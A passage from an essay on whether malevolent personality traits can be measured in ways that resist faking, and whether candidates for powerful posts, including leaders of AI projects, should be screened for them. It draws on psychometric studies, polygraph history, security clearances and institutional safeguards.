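| Egocentricity (part of psychopathy) | −0.27 | −0.94 |
| Callousness (part of psychopathy) | −0.30 | −0.86 |

Scores on the two Machiavellianism scales moved in opposite directions. The longer scale includes statements about working hard and thinking before acting, which most applicants would happily agree with. Self-rated callousness changed little, but students who answered honestly already averaged 1.66 on a scale from 1 to 4, so their scores had little room to fall. A very callous person could lower their score much further.

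*People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bojana Dinić and Irena Boskovic in which 104 Serbian adults, mostly young women, took the Short Dark Tetrad twice. When they imagined applying for a job, their psychopathy and sadism scores fell, their narcissism scores rose and their Machiavellianism scores stayed the same. More Machiavellian people exaggerated their warmth and virtue less than others did. Dinić and Boskovic suggest that these people wanted to stay believable. If so, they may also escape the "lie scales" in some questionnaires, which are meant to detect claims of implausible virtue.

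Faking matters most when some people do it more than others. Suppose a cut-off identifies the top 5% of respondents when everyone answers honestly. If everyone fakes enough to lower their score by 0.4 standard deviations, only 2% will exceed it, and if they lower it by a full standard deviation, only 0.4% will. An examiner can correct for this by lowering the cut-off, because everyone's rank stays the same. But no cut-off will work if the most malevolent people fake the most. People with stronger dark traits say they are more willing to fake in job interviews.

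One possible remedy is the forced-choice format, in which people must choose between statements that sound about equally attractive. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, a meta-analysis of forced-choice tests of general personality, found that scores rise only slightly when the stakes are high (an effect size of 0.06). But *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* (Valone and Meade, 2024) tested the format on dark traits and found that it did not reduce faking. Perhaps it is hard to write an equally attractive alternative to a statement about cruelty, unless the alternative is also unpleasant.

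Applicants can now get help from AI too. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT on a test of job-related traits. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently fake better than people. Coaching helped it avoid detection by an overclaiming questionnaire, which catches people who claim to know about things that do not exist. Current models are much more capable, so these results probably understate how well an applicant could now cheat.

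### Interviews

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions and notice contradictions, but people can fake their answers in interviews too. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) interviewed the same participants twice, and the participants scored better when told to respond as applicants than when told to be honest.

The Psychopathy Checklist is harder to fake because the examiner also reads the person's files. But when Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) combined studies of violence-risk tests, they found that the Checklist's Factor 1, which covers callousness and manipulation, predicted men's violence no better than chance. The items about impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour did better. We can therefore learn little about callous people with self-control from the Checklist's success in predicting crime.

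Prisoners seeking parole have a strong reason to deceive the officials who decide their cases. Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009) studied 310 male prisoners in Canada and found that those whom the Checklist classed as psychopaths were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to get early release, although they did worse afterwards. They may have persuaded the officials to release them. If so, the Checklist identified people who were still able to persuade professionals.

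Examiners can also be biased. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher Checklist scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. A political party that hired someone to examine its own candidate could expect a similar effect.

### Informants and background investigations

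An informant report is a personality rating by someone who knows the person. In 360-degree assessments, superiors, colleagues and subordinates all rate the same person. Informants have seen how the person behaves over time, so their ratings depend on their own honesty rather than the person's. In Walker and MacCann's experiment, students imagining a job application distorted their ratings of a friend about as readily as their ratings of themselves, and more readily for some parts of psychopathy. A real informant who hopes to benefit from a friend's promotion has more reason to lie than those students did.

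Althaus and Baumann add that a malevolent person may charm, bribe or manipulate the people who rate them. One reader of Harris's essay thought that people with dark traits often have to change jobs or friends because others find them out, so ratings could at least catch those people. Another reader had first dismissed such ratings as too easy to manipulate, but largely agreed with this for people who have little power. She worried more about powerful people, whose subordinates may fear revenge, and about narcissists with devoted followers.

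As remedies, she suggested strict anonymity and examiners who know how dark traits can appear to different people. Such examiners would look at the spread of ratings as well as the average. If ten colleagues all rate someone 3 out of 5 for kindness, the average is the same as if five give 1 and five give 5. The split is more worrying, especially if the low ratings come from subordinates, as they did for Babiak's psychopathic managers.

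Background investigations use informants the candidate did not choose, as well as official records. For a top-secret security clearance, American investigators interview former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, and review medical and psychiatric records. Althaus and Baumann suggest that private investigators could do something similar for other powerful positions. Fooling a thorough investigator is much harder than giving the right answers on a questionnaire, because the person must have behaved well for decades or silenced everyone who knew otherwise.

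A strategic person might still hide their malevolence from a background investigation, and investigators make mistakes. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames kept his clearance for about nine years while he sold secrets to Moscow, although he was spending far more than he earned. There is no good estimate of how accurately these investigations identify malevolence, because they are meant to find disloyal or unreliable people and governments do not measure the dark traits of those they approve. For people who have already held some power, an investigation is still probably the best available measure, since it relies on what they did when they had the chance to hurt others.

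### Tests that hide their purpose

Another approach is to give people a task without telling them what it measures. Althaus and Baumann read some of the research on these "objective" personality tests and concluded that the few that exist seem to have low validity.

The Conditional Reasoning Test for Aggression looks like a test of logic. Each question has two answers that make sense, one of which relies on an assumption that aggressive people tend to make, such as that other people are hostile. The test's developers reported an average correlation of 0.44 between scores and bad behaviour such as theft or skipping work. Berry, Sackett and Tobares (2010) combined more studies and estimated it at 0.16. LeBreton and colleagues (2007) found that people could fake the test once they knew its purpose, and that purpose would be hard to keep secret if every candidate for high office had to take it.

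Other tests tempt people to cheat when they think nobody will know. Moshagen and colleagues' coin task works this way, but it is much better at comparing groups than at judging one person. A quarter of participants will actually toss two heads. If 40% of the rest lie, another 30% of all participants will falsely report two heads, so nearly half of the 55% who report two heads will be telling the truth.

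Some police forces secretly stage situations to see whether an officer will steal or take a bribe. These tests are hard to cheat because an officer who never knows which situations are real would have to behave well all the time. But they are expensive, and they would have to target the right person with a temptation that person might act on. For example, a lost wallet may not work on someone planning to seize control of an AI project, who has little reason to steal from it.

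### Physiological measures

The body reacts to frightening or upsetting things in ways that people do not fully control. A commenter on Harris's essay collected measures that might reveal a weak reaction to other people's distress:

- electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity within milliseconds of someone seeing a frightened face;
- pupillometry, which measures how much the pupils widen at unpleasant pictures;
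- startle tests, which measure how strongly people blink in response to a sudden stimulus while they look at unpleasant pictures;
- near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track oxygen in blood near the brain's surface.

She warned that many of the effects were too small for any one of these measures to be useful alone. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, is an example. In a meta-analysis by Lorber (2004), psychopathic people had resting skin conductance about 0.3 standard deviations lower than others. If both groups' readings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen psychopath will have a lower reading than a randomly chosen non-psychopath about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

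The commenter hoped that a set of measures would do better if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each of *k* measures has a correlation of *r* with malevolence, and nothing else makes them agree. The average of all *k* then has a correlation of

√(*kr*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²)).

If each measure has *r* = 0.2 and their errors are unrelated, combining five gives a correlation of about 0.41 and combining ten gives 0.54. That would be useful but far from decisive. But the errors are probably related, because tiredness, medication or boredom could affect every reading. A candidate who ignored the pictures and thought about something else might also disrupt several measures at once.

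People can deliberately influence some of these reactions, for example by breathing fast. Polygraphs, the best-known case, record breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. Harris cites an estimate that they are right 77–95% of the time, but Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying. Examiners also look for signs of lying about a particular fact, such as contact with a foreign agent, and a callous person who has done nothing illegal may have no such fact to hide.

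### Brain scans

Althaus and Baumann thought that brain scans might be especially hard to manipulate. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, and a scan might show that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, while watching others in pain. Althaus and Baumann had not investigated this in detail and recommended starting with a review of the research.

Some of that research suggests that people could fake the result. Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands caressing or hitting each other. The offenders showed less activity in brain regions that are active when people have such experiences themselves. Most of the difference disappeared when the offenders were asked to try to feel what the people in the films felt. A candidate who knew what the scan was for could make the same effort.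 In a study of lie detection, Ganis and colleagues (2011) used fMRI to identify every liar among 26 people, but accuracy fell to 33% when the participants secretly made tiny movements of their fingers and toes.

Researchers also have trouble finding suitable people to train a predictor on. They scan people known to be malevolent and people known not to be, and a computer searches for patterns that separate the two groups. The easiest malevolent people to find are diagnosed psychopaths, who are often in prison. They are also more likely than other people to be impulsive, to have used drugs and to have had head injuries. The computer may learn to recognise these characteristics, and it will then fail to flag a callous person who has none of them.

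For example, Aharoni and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 96 male offenders during a test of self-control. Those with low activity in a region involved in controlling impulses were about twice as likely as the others to be arrested again within four years. A patient, calculating person would presumably do well on this test.

The pattern might even be reversed in people who avoid getting caught. Ishikawa and colleagues (2001) compared 13 psychopaths without criminal convictions with 16 who had been convicted, all living in the community. When they had to prepare a speech about their faults, the unconvicted men's heart rates rose more than the convicted men's. A test that took a weak stress response as the sign of psychopathy would tend to miss the unconvicted men. This result could easily be a fluke, because the study included so few men.

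Many imaging studies are about this small. Button and colleagues (2013), whom Althaus and Baumann cite, estimated that a typical neuroscience study had only about a 21% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are right. With a 20% chance of detecting each real effect, they will find 40. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, they will also get 40 false positives from the 800 wrong ideas, so half their discoveries will be false. They will also often overestimate the real effects they find, because a small study can detect an effect only when chance exaggerates it.

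Reviews can make differences in psychopaths' brains look far more consistent than the original studies found. Jalava and colleagues (2021) examined studies of brain structure in people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist. About 64% of the results in the original studies showed no effect, but such results made up only about 9% of those that reviewers cited.

### Language models as judges

AI models can also estimate personality from what people write. Peters and Matz (2024) gave two of the models behind ChatGPT the Facebook posts of 1,000 people. The models' estimates of the Big Five traits had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's questionnaire answers. This correlation is impressive for models with no special training for the task, but too weak for deciding who can be trusted with great power. The users also had no reason to write with such a test in mind, and the Big Five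 do not include sadism.

More capable models may do better, especially if they can read years of private messages. But a candidate who expected a model to read his writing could have another model write it. Older private messages would be harder to fake, though an examiner would have to get permission to read them or violate the candidate's privacy.

### The 2024 case for optimism

Harris argued that researchers should nevertheless work on better measures. He called his essay an "initial braindump" of the case in favour, and wrote that he seemed more optimistic than anyone he had spoken to. He thought a test should be difficult to game, but not necessarily "manipulation-proof". It could be noisy and imperfect as long as it improved on organisations' current screening, which he described as indirect and disorganised. An employer could treat the result as one piece of information among many.

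He gave several reasons to expect progress. Few people work on the problem, so some easy improvements may remain. Companies might pay for better tests, and keeping cruel people out of power should appeal to almost everyone. Effective altruism organisations could try new tests first, partly because he thought the movement might attract some people with malevolent traits. He also pointed out that employers already use security clearances, personality tests and polygraphs. However, polygraphs are unreliable, and their use shows that organisations will adopt a bad test and keep using it.

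Harris mostly proposed starting with modest research, such as reviews of what is known about hard-to-fake tests and the biology of dark traits. He also wanted case studies of how institutions had used similar tests.

The strongest criticism came from William McAuliffe, who wrote his doctorate on how people's efforts to look good distort measures of kindness and antisocial traits. He initially had high hopes for behavioural tasks and text analysis but became much more pessimistic. In his experience, tests that are harder to fake are also much noisier, so easily faked questionnaires usually predict individuals' behaviour better despite their biases. He also disagreed that the subject was neglected, because several branches of psychology study both dark traits and faking.

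The commenter who had collected the physiological measures agreed with McAuliffe about questionnaires. She considered them worse than useless for screening but valuable in anonymous research, and she thought few people had worked on the alternatives. McAuliffe had also doubted that anyone could use hard-to-fake tests on a large scale. She replied that this might not matter, because very few positions give someone great influence over advanced AI, and an expensive test could be worthwhile for those. This is a good answer to the problem of cost, but it does not make a noisy test more accurate.

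No manipulation-proof measure of malevolence exists. A careful background investigation may meet Harris's lower standard, but that is a judgement about how hard the investigation would be to fool, and nobody has measured its accuracy. To show that a test met the higher standard, researchers would need to try it on callous, self-controlled people who knew how it worked and badly wanted to pass. They would also need an independent way to identify those people. Perhaps the most practical method would be to test many ambitious people early in their careers, keep the results secret, and see decades later which of them had abused their power. The results would come too late if transformative AI arrives soon.

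## Screening candidates for powerful positions

Even if researchers developed a fairly accurate test for malevolence, it would make some mistakes, and it would protect people only if someone used it to keep dangerous candidates out of power. Althaus and Baumann proposed screening heads of government and chief executives. They also proposed screening anyone whose feedback trains a very powerful AI system, because that person could have enormous influence over the long-term future.

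### The proposal

Althaus and Baumann compared the malevolence test to a security clearance. Few people would accept an intrusive investigation for a routine job, but they do accept one when the stakes are high. Candidates for very powerful posts might accept the test for the same reason, and honest candidates would gain a credible way to show that they are trustworthy. Althaus and Baumann thought the test could be valuable even if only a few companies or government departments used it. It would help those organisations, but the people they reject may apply to a rival that does no testing.

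The test could also create common knowledge, because everyone who distrusted a candidate would know that the others had seen the same result. Party leaders who each privately feared a colleague could then act together. Althaus and Baumann argue that this would have made Hitler, Stalin and Mao much less likely to gain power.

Their argument assumes that people trust the test and already have a strong norm of acting on it. Without that norm, shared knowledge may achieve little. Lenin's warning about Stalin failed even though delegates to the May 1924 Communist Party congress had heard it, partly because Zinoviev and Kamenev thought Trotsky was the greater threat.

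### How often the test would be wrong

A test's sensitivity is the share of malevolent people it flags, and its specificity is the share of other people it passes. Assume a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which is probably better than any existing test could achieve with people who are trying to hide their malevolence. If *b* is the share of candidates who are malevolent, the share of flagged candidates who are malevolent is

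0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)).

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 candidates. In the first row, malevolent people are the top 1% for dark traits. The other two rows use Sanz-García and colleagues' estimates of how common psychopathy is among all adults and among workers in certain organisations. The estimate for workers is very uncertain.

| Malevolent share of candidates | Malevolent and flagged | Malevolent but passed | Wrongly flagged | Malevolent share of those flagged | Malevolent share of those who pass |
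|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 4.5% | 36 | 9 | 96 | 27% | 1.0% |
| 12.9% | 103 | 26 | 87 | 54% | 3.2% |

In the first row, 99 of the 107 people the test flags are not malevolent. If only one candidate in a thousand has the feared combination of callousness, self-control and ambition, more than 99% of those flagged will not have it.

The last column matters more for public safety. In the first two rows, the malevolent share of those who pass screening is less than a quarter of the share among all candidates, and in the third row it is about a quarter. If ten people ran the projects that built transformative AI, screening would reduce the chance that at least one was in the most malevolent 1% from about 10% to 2%. If malevolent people were nine times as likely as others to reach such posts, the chance would fall from 58% to 18%.

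These gains depend on the test working equally well on everyone. If it caught only 20% of patient, self-controlled people, their share would fall only from 1% to 0.9%. Repeated attempts would also weaken the test. Someone with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

### Which mistake costs more

In the first row, rejecting everyone the test flags prevents eight malevolent appointments but causes 99 wrongful rejections. This is worthwhile if one malevolent appointment does more than about 12 times as much expected harm as one wrongful rejection. In the second row it has to do about three times as much harm, and in the third it can do slightly less.

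The bar of 12 times is high for a shop manager but low for someone who would have unchecked control of transformative AI, provided there are other good candidates. A company that wrongly rejects its first choice can usually appoint its second, so it loses only as much as the first would have been better.

Wrongly rejecting a candidate would do more harm in some cases than in others. In an election, voters would lose a candidate they wanted, perhaps the only one who represented them. An AI project might lose an unusually careful leader and appoint a reckless one who passed the screening. The case for strict screening is therefore strongest for appointed posts with great power and many qualified applicants.

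### What existing screening looks for

Althaus's impression is that security clearances mostly catch impulsive behaviour, such as crime and drug use, and would often miss strategic malevolence. American guidelines are somewhat broader, and since 2017 have listed manipulative, exploitative and chronically deceitful behaviour among the possible warning signs, alongside debts, drinking and foreign ties. But American presidents and members of Congress don't need a clearance, because winning the election gives them access to secrets. A Czech reader commented on Althaus and Baumann's essay that, as far as he knew, his country's president didn't have one either.

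Under the US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the 1960s, officials review the medical and personnel records of people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors and colleagues then continuously watch them for heavy drinking, drug use, carelessness and erratic behaviour. This should find people who are unstable or unreliable, but it would probably miss a callous officer who is calm and sober.

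The programme does not cover the person who can order a launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

British bank regulators come closer to screening powerful people, because they must approve a bank's most senior managers before those managers start work. They consider honesty and integrity as well as competence, and rely mainly on a person's record rather than a personality test. A government could license the heads of AI projects in the same way without waiting for a better test.

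Private employers have tested people on a much larger scale. American companies gave about 1.7 million polygraph tests in 1985, according to a source that Althaus cites, though FindLaw, a legal information site, gives a figure of four million a year. In June 1988 the Employee Polygraph Protection Act banned most private employers from using them. This ended about 85% of the testing, according to Cross (1989, *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*). The law exempts government agencies (Department of Labor, *Employment Law Guide*).

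Many employers turned to written integrity tests. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used them. Some questions were openly about honesty, such as "how honest are you?", while others had a disguised purpose, such as "do you make your bed?" Researchers disagreed about whether the tests worked, but they were cheap, and a company accused of negligent hiring could cite them as evidence that it had been careful.

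Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) were among the study's critics, arguing in *Integrity Testing* that it could mislead businesses and lawmakers about the tests' usefulness. Jones and Harris worked for testing companies.

Althaus takes the popularity of integrity tests as a sign that some organisations would adopt a better test. This seems plausible for junior staff, but employers mostly gave integrity tests to applicants for jobs such as shop clerk, so their use is weak evidence that executives would agree to a test that might lead to their own dismissal.

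### Polygraphs and spies

In October 1999, Congress ordered the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to give polygraph tests to many more people. The Congressional Research Service (2003) puts the new total at 13,000. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, then examined whether these tests could find spies.

National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes an example with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes that a randomly chosen spy has a 90% chance of giving a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee, which is more accurate than the evidence supports. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails:

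| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| High, to spare loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the low threshold, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The high threshold raises this to about one in 20, but most of the spies pass. The Council considered this trade-off unacceptable and advised against relying on polygraphs to screen employees.

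If an agency used polygraphs anyway, the Council wanted a failed test to lead only to further investigation, not to dismissal. Doctors often follow an imperfect test with a more accurate one, although no such second test exists for the polygraph. In screening for malevolence, the second step could be a background investigation. Suppose it were as accurate as the first test in the earlier example, and its errors were unrelated to that test's errors. Of the 107 people flagged in the first row, it would flag about 16, six of them malevolent. This would be far fairer to innocent candidates, but nearly four of the ten malevolent candidates would get through instead of two.

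The Council also warned that people who trust a test too much may relax other precautions. A malevolent politician who passed would have something like an official certificate of good character, so colleagues might dismiss later warning signs. But the Council thought polygraphs might deter some wrongdoers from applying. Deterrence works only while people believe in the test, and the most strategic candidates are likely to find out how accurate it is.

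Six years after this advice, the government was still using polygraphs, and the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) listed both ending and expanding the screening among the options for Congress.

### Presidential candidates in Indonesia

In Indonesia, a large democracy, doctors examine everyone who wants to run for president or vice-president. The examination includes psychiatric tests, and parties have to replace anyone the doctors declare unfit, according to The Jakarta Post's *Presidential, VP hopefuls can be replaced if unfit* (2018). VOI, an Indonesian news site, reported that 50 doctors and two psychologists spent eight to ten hours examining one pair of candidates in October 2023. All three pairs passed that year. Tempo's *KPU Declares Running Presidential Candidates Pass Medical Check Up* notes that the head of the election commission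 gave no details of their medical conditions.

The mental examination tests whether candidates can do the job. VOI's *PB IDI Reminds Health Checks For Presidential And Vice Presidential Candidates Must Be Independent* (2023) describes its purpose as making sure they can observe, analyse, decide and communicate. A strategic psychopath can do all four. A citizen later complained to the Constitutional Court that the election law set no standard for psychological tests, but he did not attend the hearing, according to MKRI's *Petitioner of Presidential Candidates Competence Review Fails to Attend Hearing* (2025), a report by the court's news service.

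Indonesia's experience also shows that such an examination can exclude someone for reasons unrelated to malevolence. In 2004 the election commission barred Abdurrahman Wahid, a nearly blind former president, on health grounds. His supporters protested because he had already governed with very poor sight.

### Abuse by rulers

Althaus and Baumann warned that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. The Soviet Union did something similar from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it locked up many dissidents in psychiatric hospitals. The authorities could hold them there without a fixed sentence and dismiss their ideas as symptoms. A common diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of the illness that developed so slowly that a patient might seem healthy. Its alleged signs included stubbornness and "reformist delusions".

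Pyotr Grigorenko, a Soviet general, campaigned for the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported. After the police arrested him in 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, whose doctors declared him mentally ill, and he remained in custody until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him a few years later found no mental illness.

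One reply in the comments on the 2020 essay was that better tests and a better understanding of malevolence would make false accusations harder. This is true where judges, journalists and scientists can check the result. Better tests would not have helped Grigorenko, because the Tashkent psychiatrists had already correctly found him sane and the state then chose other doctors.

A psychological test probably adds little to the power of a dictator who can already imprison anyone. The danger may be greater in a weak democracy, where a president wants a respectable reason to bar a rival. Iran's Guardian Council, which vets candidates, approved seven of the 592 people who registered to run for president in 2021. A similar body that used secret psychological test results would be even harder to challenge.

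A right to a second examination by independent experts and a rule letting rival parties choose some of the examiners would each protect innocent candidates. But every extra examination gives a malevolent candidate another chance to pass.

### Discrimination and stigma

Another objection is that a malevolence test judges people for traits they did not choose and may be unable to change, even if they have never hurt anyone. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for partly innate traits, such as intelligence. Refusing someone a post is also different from punishing them, and nobody has a right to become president or run an AI company. The reply is weaker if the evidence comes from a brain scan and the person has behaved well for decades, because the behaviour may be better evidence than the scan.

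A test could also flag members of some groups too often. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph as liars do. Even a perfectly accurate test would reject more men than women, because dark traits are more common among men.

Some laws would restrict such screening. In 2005 an American appeals court ruled that Rent-A-Center, a chain of shops, had broken disability law by giving a psychiatric questionnaire to employees who wanted promotion. The law allows medical examinations of employees when a job requires them, so a company might still be able to justify one for an extremely powerful post. Althaus and Baumann also worried that testing a few leaders might make personality tests more common for everyone else.

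A commenter on their essay thought that people would oppose even a perfect test because they feared being labeled malevolent. Someone who controls his malevolent tendencies and has no great ambitions might reasonably fear that nobody would hire him or talk to him again. Kind people might also fear failing the test. The commenter suggested describing people who fail as too risky for great power, since someone with that label could still have friends, a spouse and a prestigious job. *Reimagining Malevolence*, a primer on the subject, also discusses replacing "malevolent" with a more neutral word.

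Althaus largely agreed. He thinks that results should generally stay private and that people who fail should lose access only to highly influential positions, such as a seat in Congress or the leadership of a top AI company. He also worries about witch hunts. He knows people with some Machiavellian and narcissistic traits who he believes use those traits for good, and he would like them to have more influence, though he admits that a supporter of Mao might have said the same about Mao.

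Private results would cause much less stigma, but they would not create the common knowledge sought in the 2020 essay. This hardly matters for an appointed post, because a board can quietly choose somebody else. In an election, however, voters cannot act on a result they never see, so somebody would have to bar the candidate without explaining why. That would be open to the same abuse as any secret vetting.

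Publishing only the names of those who pass would not solve this. If nearly everyone who passed announced it, voters would assume that a silent candidate had failed. However, silence may not hurt a candidate much. Donald Trump broke with a long-standing custom by refusing to publish his tax returns and still won the 2016 election.

### Who would agree to it

Powerful people, including those with the most to hide, often decide whether anyone tests them. Party leaders write the rules for choosing candidates, and founders of AI companies appoint themselves. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so nobody inside the company could make him take a test. Testing people before they become powerful would be easier, but would mean testing many more, most of whom will never run anything important.

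Organisations may also see little reason to test candidates if they trust their own judgement of character, or if callous or narcissistic leaders help them compete. One commenter pointed out that employers could already test for psychopathy but generally don't, which suggests strong resistance. He had heard that large organisations prefer Myers–Briggs, a popular but less predictive personality test, to the Big Five because no Myers–Briggs result sounds bad.

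Althaus conceded that the barriers are substantial but thought voters might one day demand such tests. That is easiest to imagine after a disaster. Congress expanded polygraph testing at the weapons laboratories soon after accusations of Chinese spying, although there was little good evidence that polygraphs could detect spies. A scandal involving a malevolent leader might create similar pressure to adopt whatever test was available.

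In a later comment, Althaus wrote that he had become more pessimistic about technological remedies. He now puts more hope in investigative journalism, support for whistleblowers and teaching people to recognise malevolent traits, none of which requires a leader's consent.

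## Institutional safeguards

Political institutions can protect people from malevolent rulers. Elections and party rules affect who gains power, while courts, newspapers and limits on emergency powers restrict what anyone can do with it. These restrictions don't require a test for malevolence, and they also apply to leaders who are reckless or corrupted by power. But a determined ruler may be able to get rid of them.

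### Democracy, polarisation and women leaders

Althaus and Baumann suggested promoting democracy and political stability, increasing the proportion of women leaders, and reducing polarisation, poverty, inequality and grievance. They also wanted strong norms against choosing malevolent leaders, even where dark traits would help a company or country get ahead. They gave most of these ideas only a sentence or two.

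Democracy has the best record, with democracies accounting for under 3% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 in data that Althaus and others later collected. The essay cites the political scientists Daniel Byman and Kenneth Pollack for the view that democracies tend to choose more trustworthy and predictable leaders. A commenter's alternative explanation is that malevolent leaders in democracies gain little by killing people. The evidence that democracy restrains leaders is much stronger than the evidence that it selects kinder ones. In the German state elections, for example, winners' dark scores were only slightly lower than losers'. Economists who study "political selection", or how institutions affect who gains power, have mostly looked at competence and honesty rather than at the very worst leaders.

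The case for stability is more mixed. Althaus and Baumann cite Jeff Colgan, who argues that revolutions favour ambitious, risk-tolerant leaders. But stability helps whoever already rules, and North Korea has been very stable. A commenter therefore suggested focusing on countries where a ruling group is about to choose its next leader, because its members then have most reason to care whether the new leader will turn on them. The commenter thought Cuba's leadership might be interested in research on malevolence, but expected less interest from Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince had already secured his position.

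Polarisation may lead voters to overlook a candidate's faults because they fear the other side more. In an experiment by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik, Americans chose between imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings. Those candidates lost only about 12% of their vote share, and voters punished them less when the two candidates' policies were further apart. This is indirect evidence that polarisation helps malevolent candidates, since a candidate can support such measures without being malevolent.

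It is less clear how to reduce polarisation. Althaus and Baumann mention electoral reform as one idea. Under plurality voting, a candidate whom 35% of voters love and 65% fear can win a three-way race, but he would lose a run-off if the 65% united behind his opponent. However, run-offs do not reliably exclude autocrats. Alexander Lukashenko won one in Belarus in 1994 with about 80% of the vote and was still president three decades later.

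The argument for more women leaders is that extreme dark traits are more common among men. Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 7.9% of men and 2.9% of women are psychopaths. If leaders resembled other people of their sex, raising the share of women from 10% to 50% would reduce the share of psychopaths among leaders by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.4%. But the estimates for men and women are both very uncertain, and if politics rewards ruthlessness, women who win power may be more ruthless than other women.

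Studies of women in power have had mixed results. Fernanda Brollo and Ugo Troiano studied Brazilian towns where a man and a woman ran a close race for mayor, and found less corruption where the woman won. Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish found that European queens between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries went to war more than kings did. The queens inherited their thrones, and enemies may have attacked some of them because they looked weak. Neither study measured dark traits, but together they suggest that electing more women would not reliably protect against war.

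### Hardship and dark traits

Poverty, inequality and conflict might help malevolent people rise to power by making others angry enough to follow them. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such conditions also make people more malevolent.

*Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that found slightly higher Dark Factor (D) scores in countries with worse conditions. The study combined figures on corruption, income inequality, poverty and homicide from 2000 to 2004 into one score for each country, and compared it with answers to an online questionnaire about 20 years later. The pattern also appeared among 144,576 people in the 50 American states, and it was stronger among younger people and in more individualistic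 countries.

The 20-year delay rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, because the respondents' present personalities cannot have caused corruption in 2002. But corruption changes slowly, so a country that was corrupt in 2002 was probably corrupt in 1982 too, and an older generation's dark traits may have contributed. That generation could have passed on its traits through genes or upbringing. Culture, language or national wealth might also affect both social conditions and respondents' answers. The American comparison removes some of these differences but not all.

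Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. Every country's average was below 3, the middle of the five-point scale, and someone who answers at random will average about 3, so random answers raise a country's average. Suppose careful respondents in two countries both average 2.2. If 5% of respondents answer at random in one country and 20% in the other, the countries' averages will be 2.24 and 2.36. The participants had also chosen to visit a website about dark personality, and Zettler and colleagues did not know how long each participant had lived in their country or state.

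The word "explain" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. The study makes it more plausible that harsh conditions increase dark traits, but a correlation of this kind cannot show whether they do, or by how much. Researchers could learn more by comparing siblings who left a violent, corrupt country at different ages. If growing up there raises D, those who left at five should score lower on average than those who left at fifteen.

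In the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*, Zettler argues that slight differences in dark traits can add up to large social harms, and that reforms might reduce these traits in future generations. If scores follow a bell curve, lowering the average by a tenth of a standard deviation would reduce the number of people above the old top-1% threshold by about a quarter. But the traits would fall mainly in today's children, most of whom won't hold positions of power for decades. The reforms would be worthwhile even without the malevolence argument, because they would reduce corruption and violence.

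### Whether the field is crowded

A commenter who worked on improving British government institutions thought Althaus and Baumann were too quick to dismiss political measures as a crowded field. He compared their argument to calling AI safety crowded because many groups are building AI. Many people promote democracy, but he saw little work in Britain on the specific rules that would stop or limit malevolent leaders.

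Althaus and Baumann replied that they had not meant to dismiss such measures and had written little about them because they knew little. They welcomed his ideas and said they would probably add some to the essay. In another exchange, one of them wrote that structural reforms seemed more promising overall than the essay's proposals. He had still thought more neglected ideas worth exploring, because not everyone is well suited to political reform.

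The two sides were partly discussing different kinds of work. One more person campaigning for democracy in general will probably add little to the work of millions, but might add a lot by working on how a party can remove its leader. The field has also become less crowded since 2020. The United States, which had been spending roughly $3 billion a year to support democracy abroad, cut most of that funding in 2025 and closed its main aid agency.

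### Party selection, feedback and emergency powers

The same commenter proposed that voters elect parties instead of individual leaders. He pointed out that Conservative members of the British parliament could replace Boris Johnson whenever they decided he was unfit, but Republicans could not do the same to Donald Trump. The Conservatives forced Johnson to resign in July 2022, after dozens of ministers quit within a few days. The US Senate can remove a president only by a two-thirds vote, and it has never done so.

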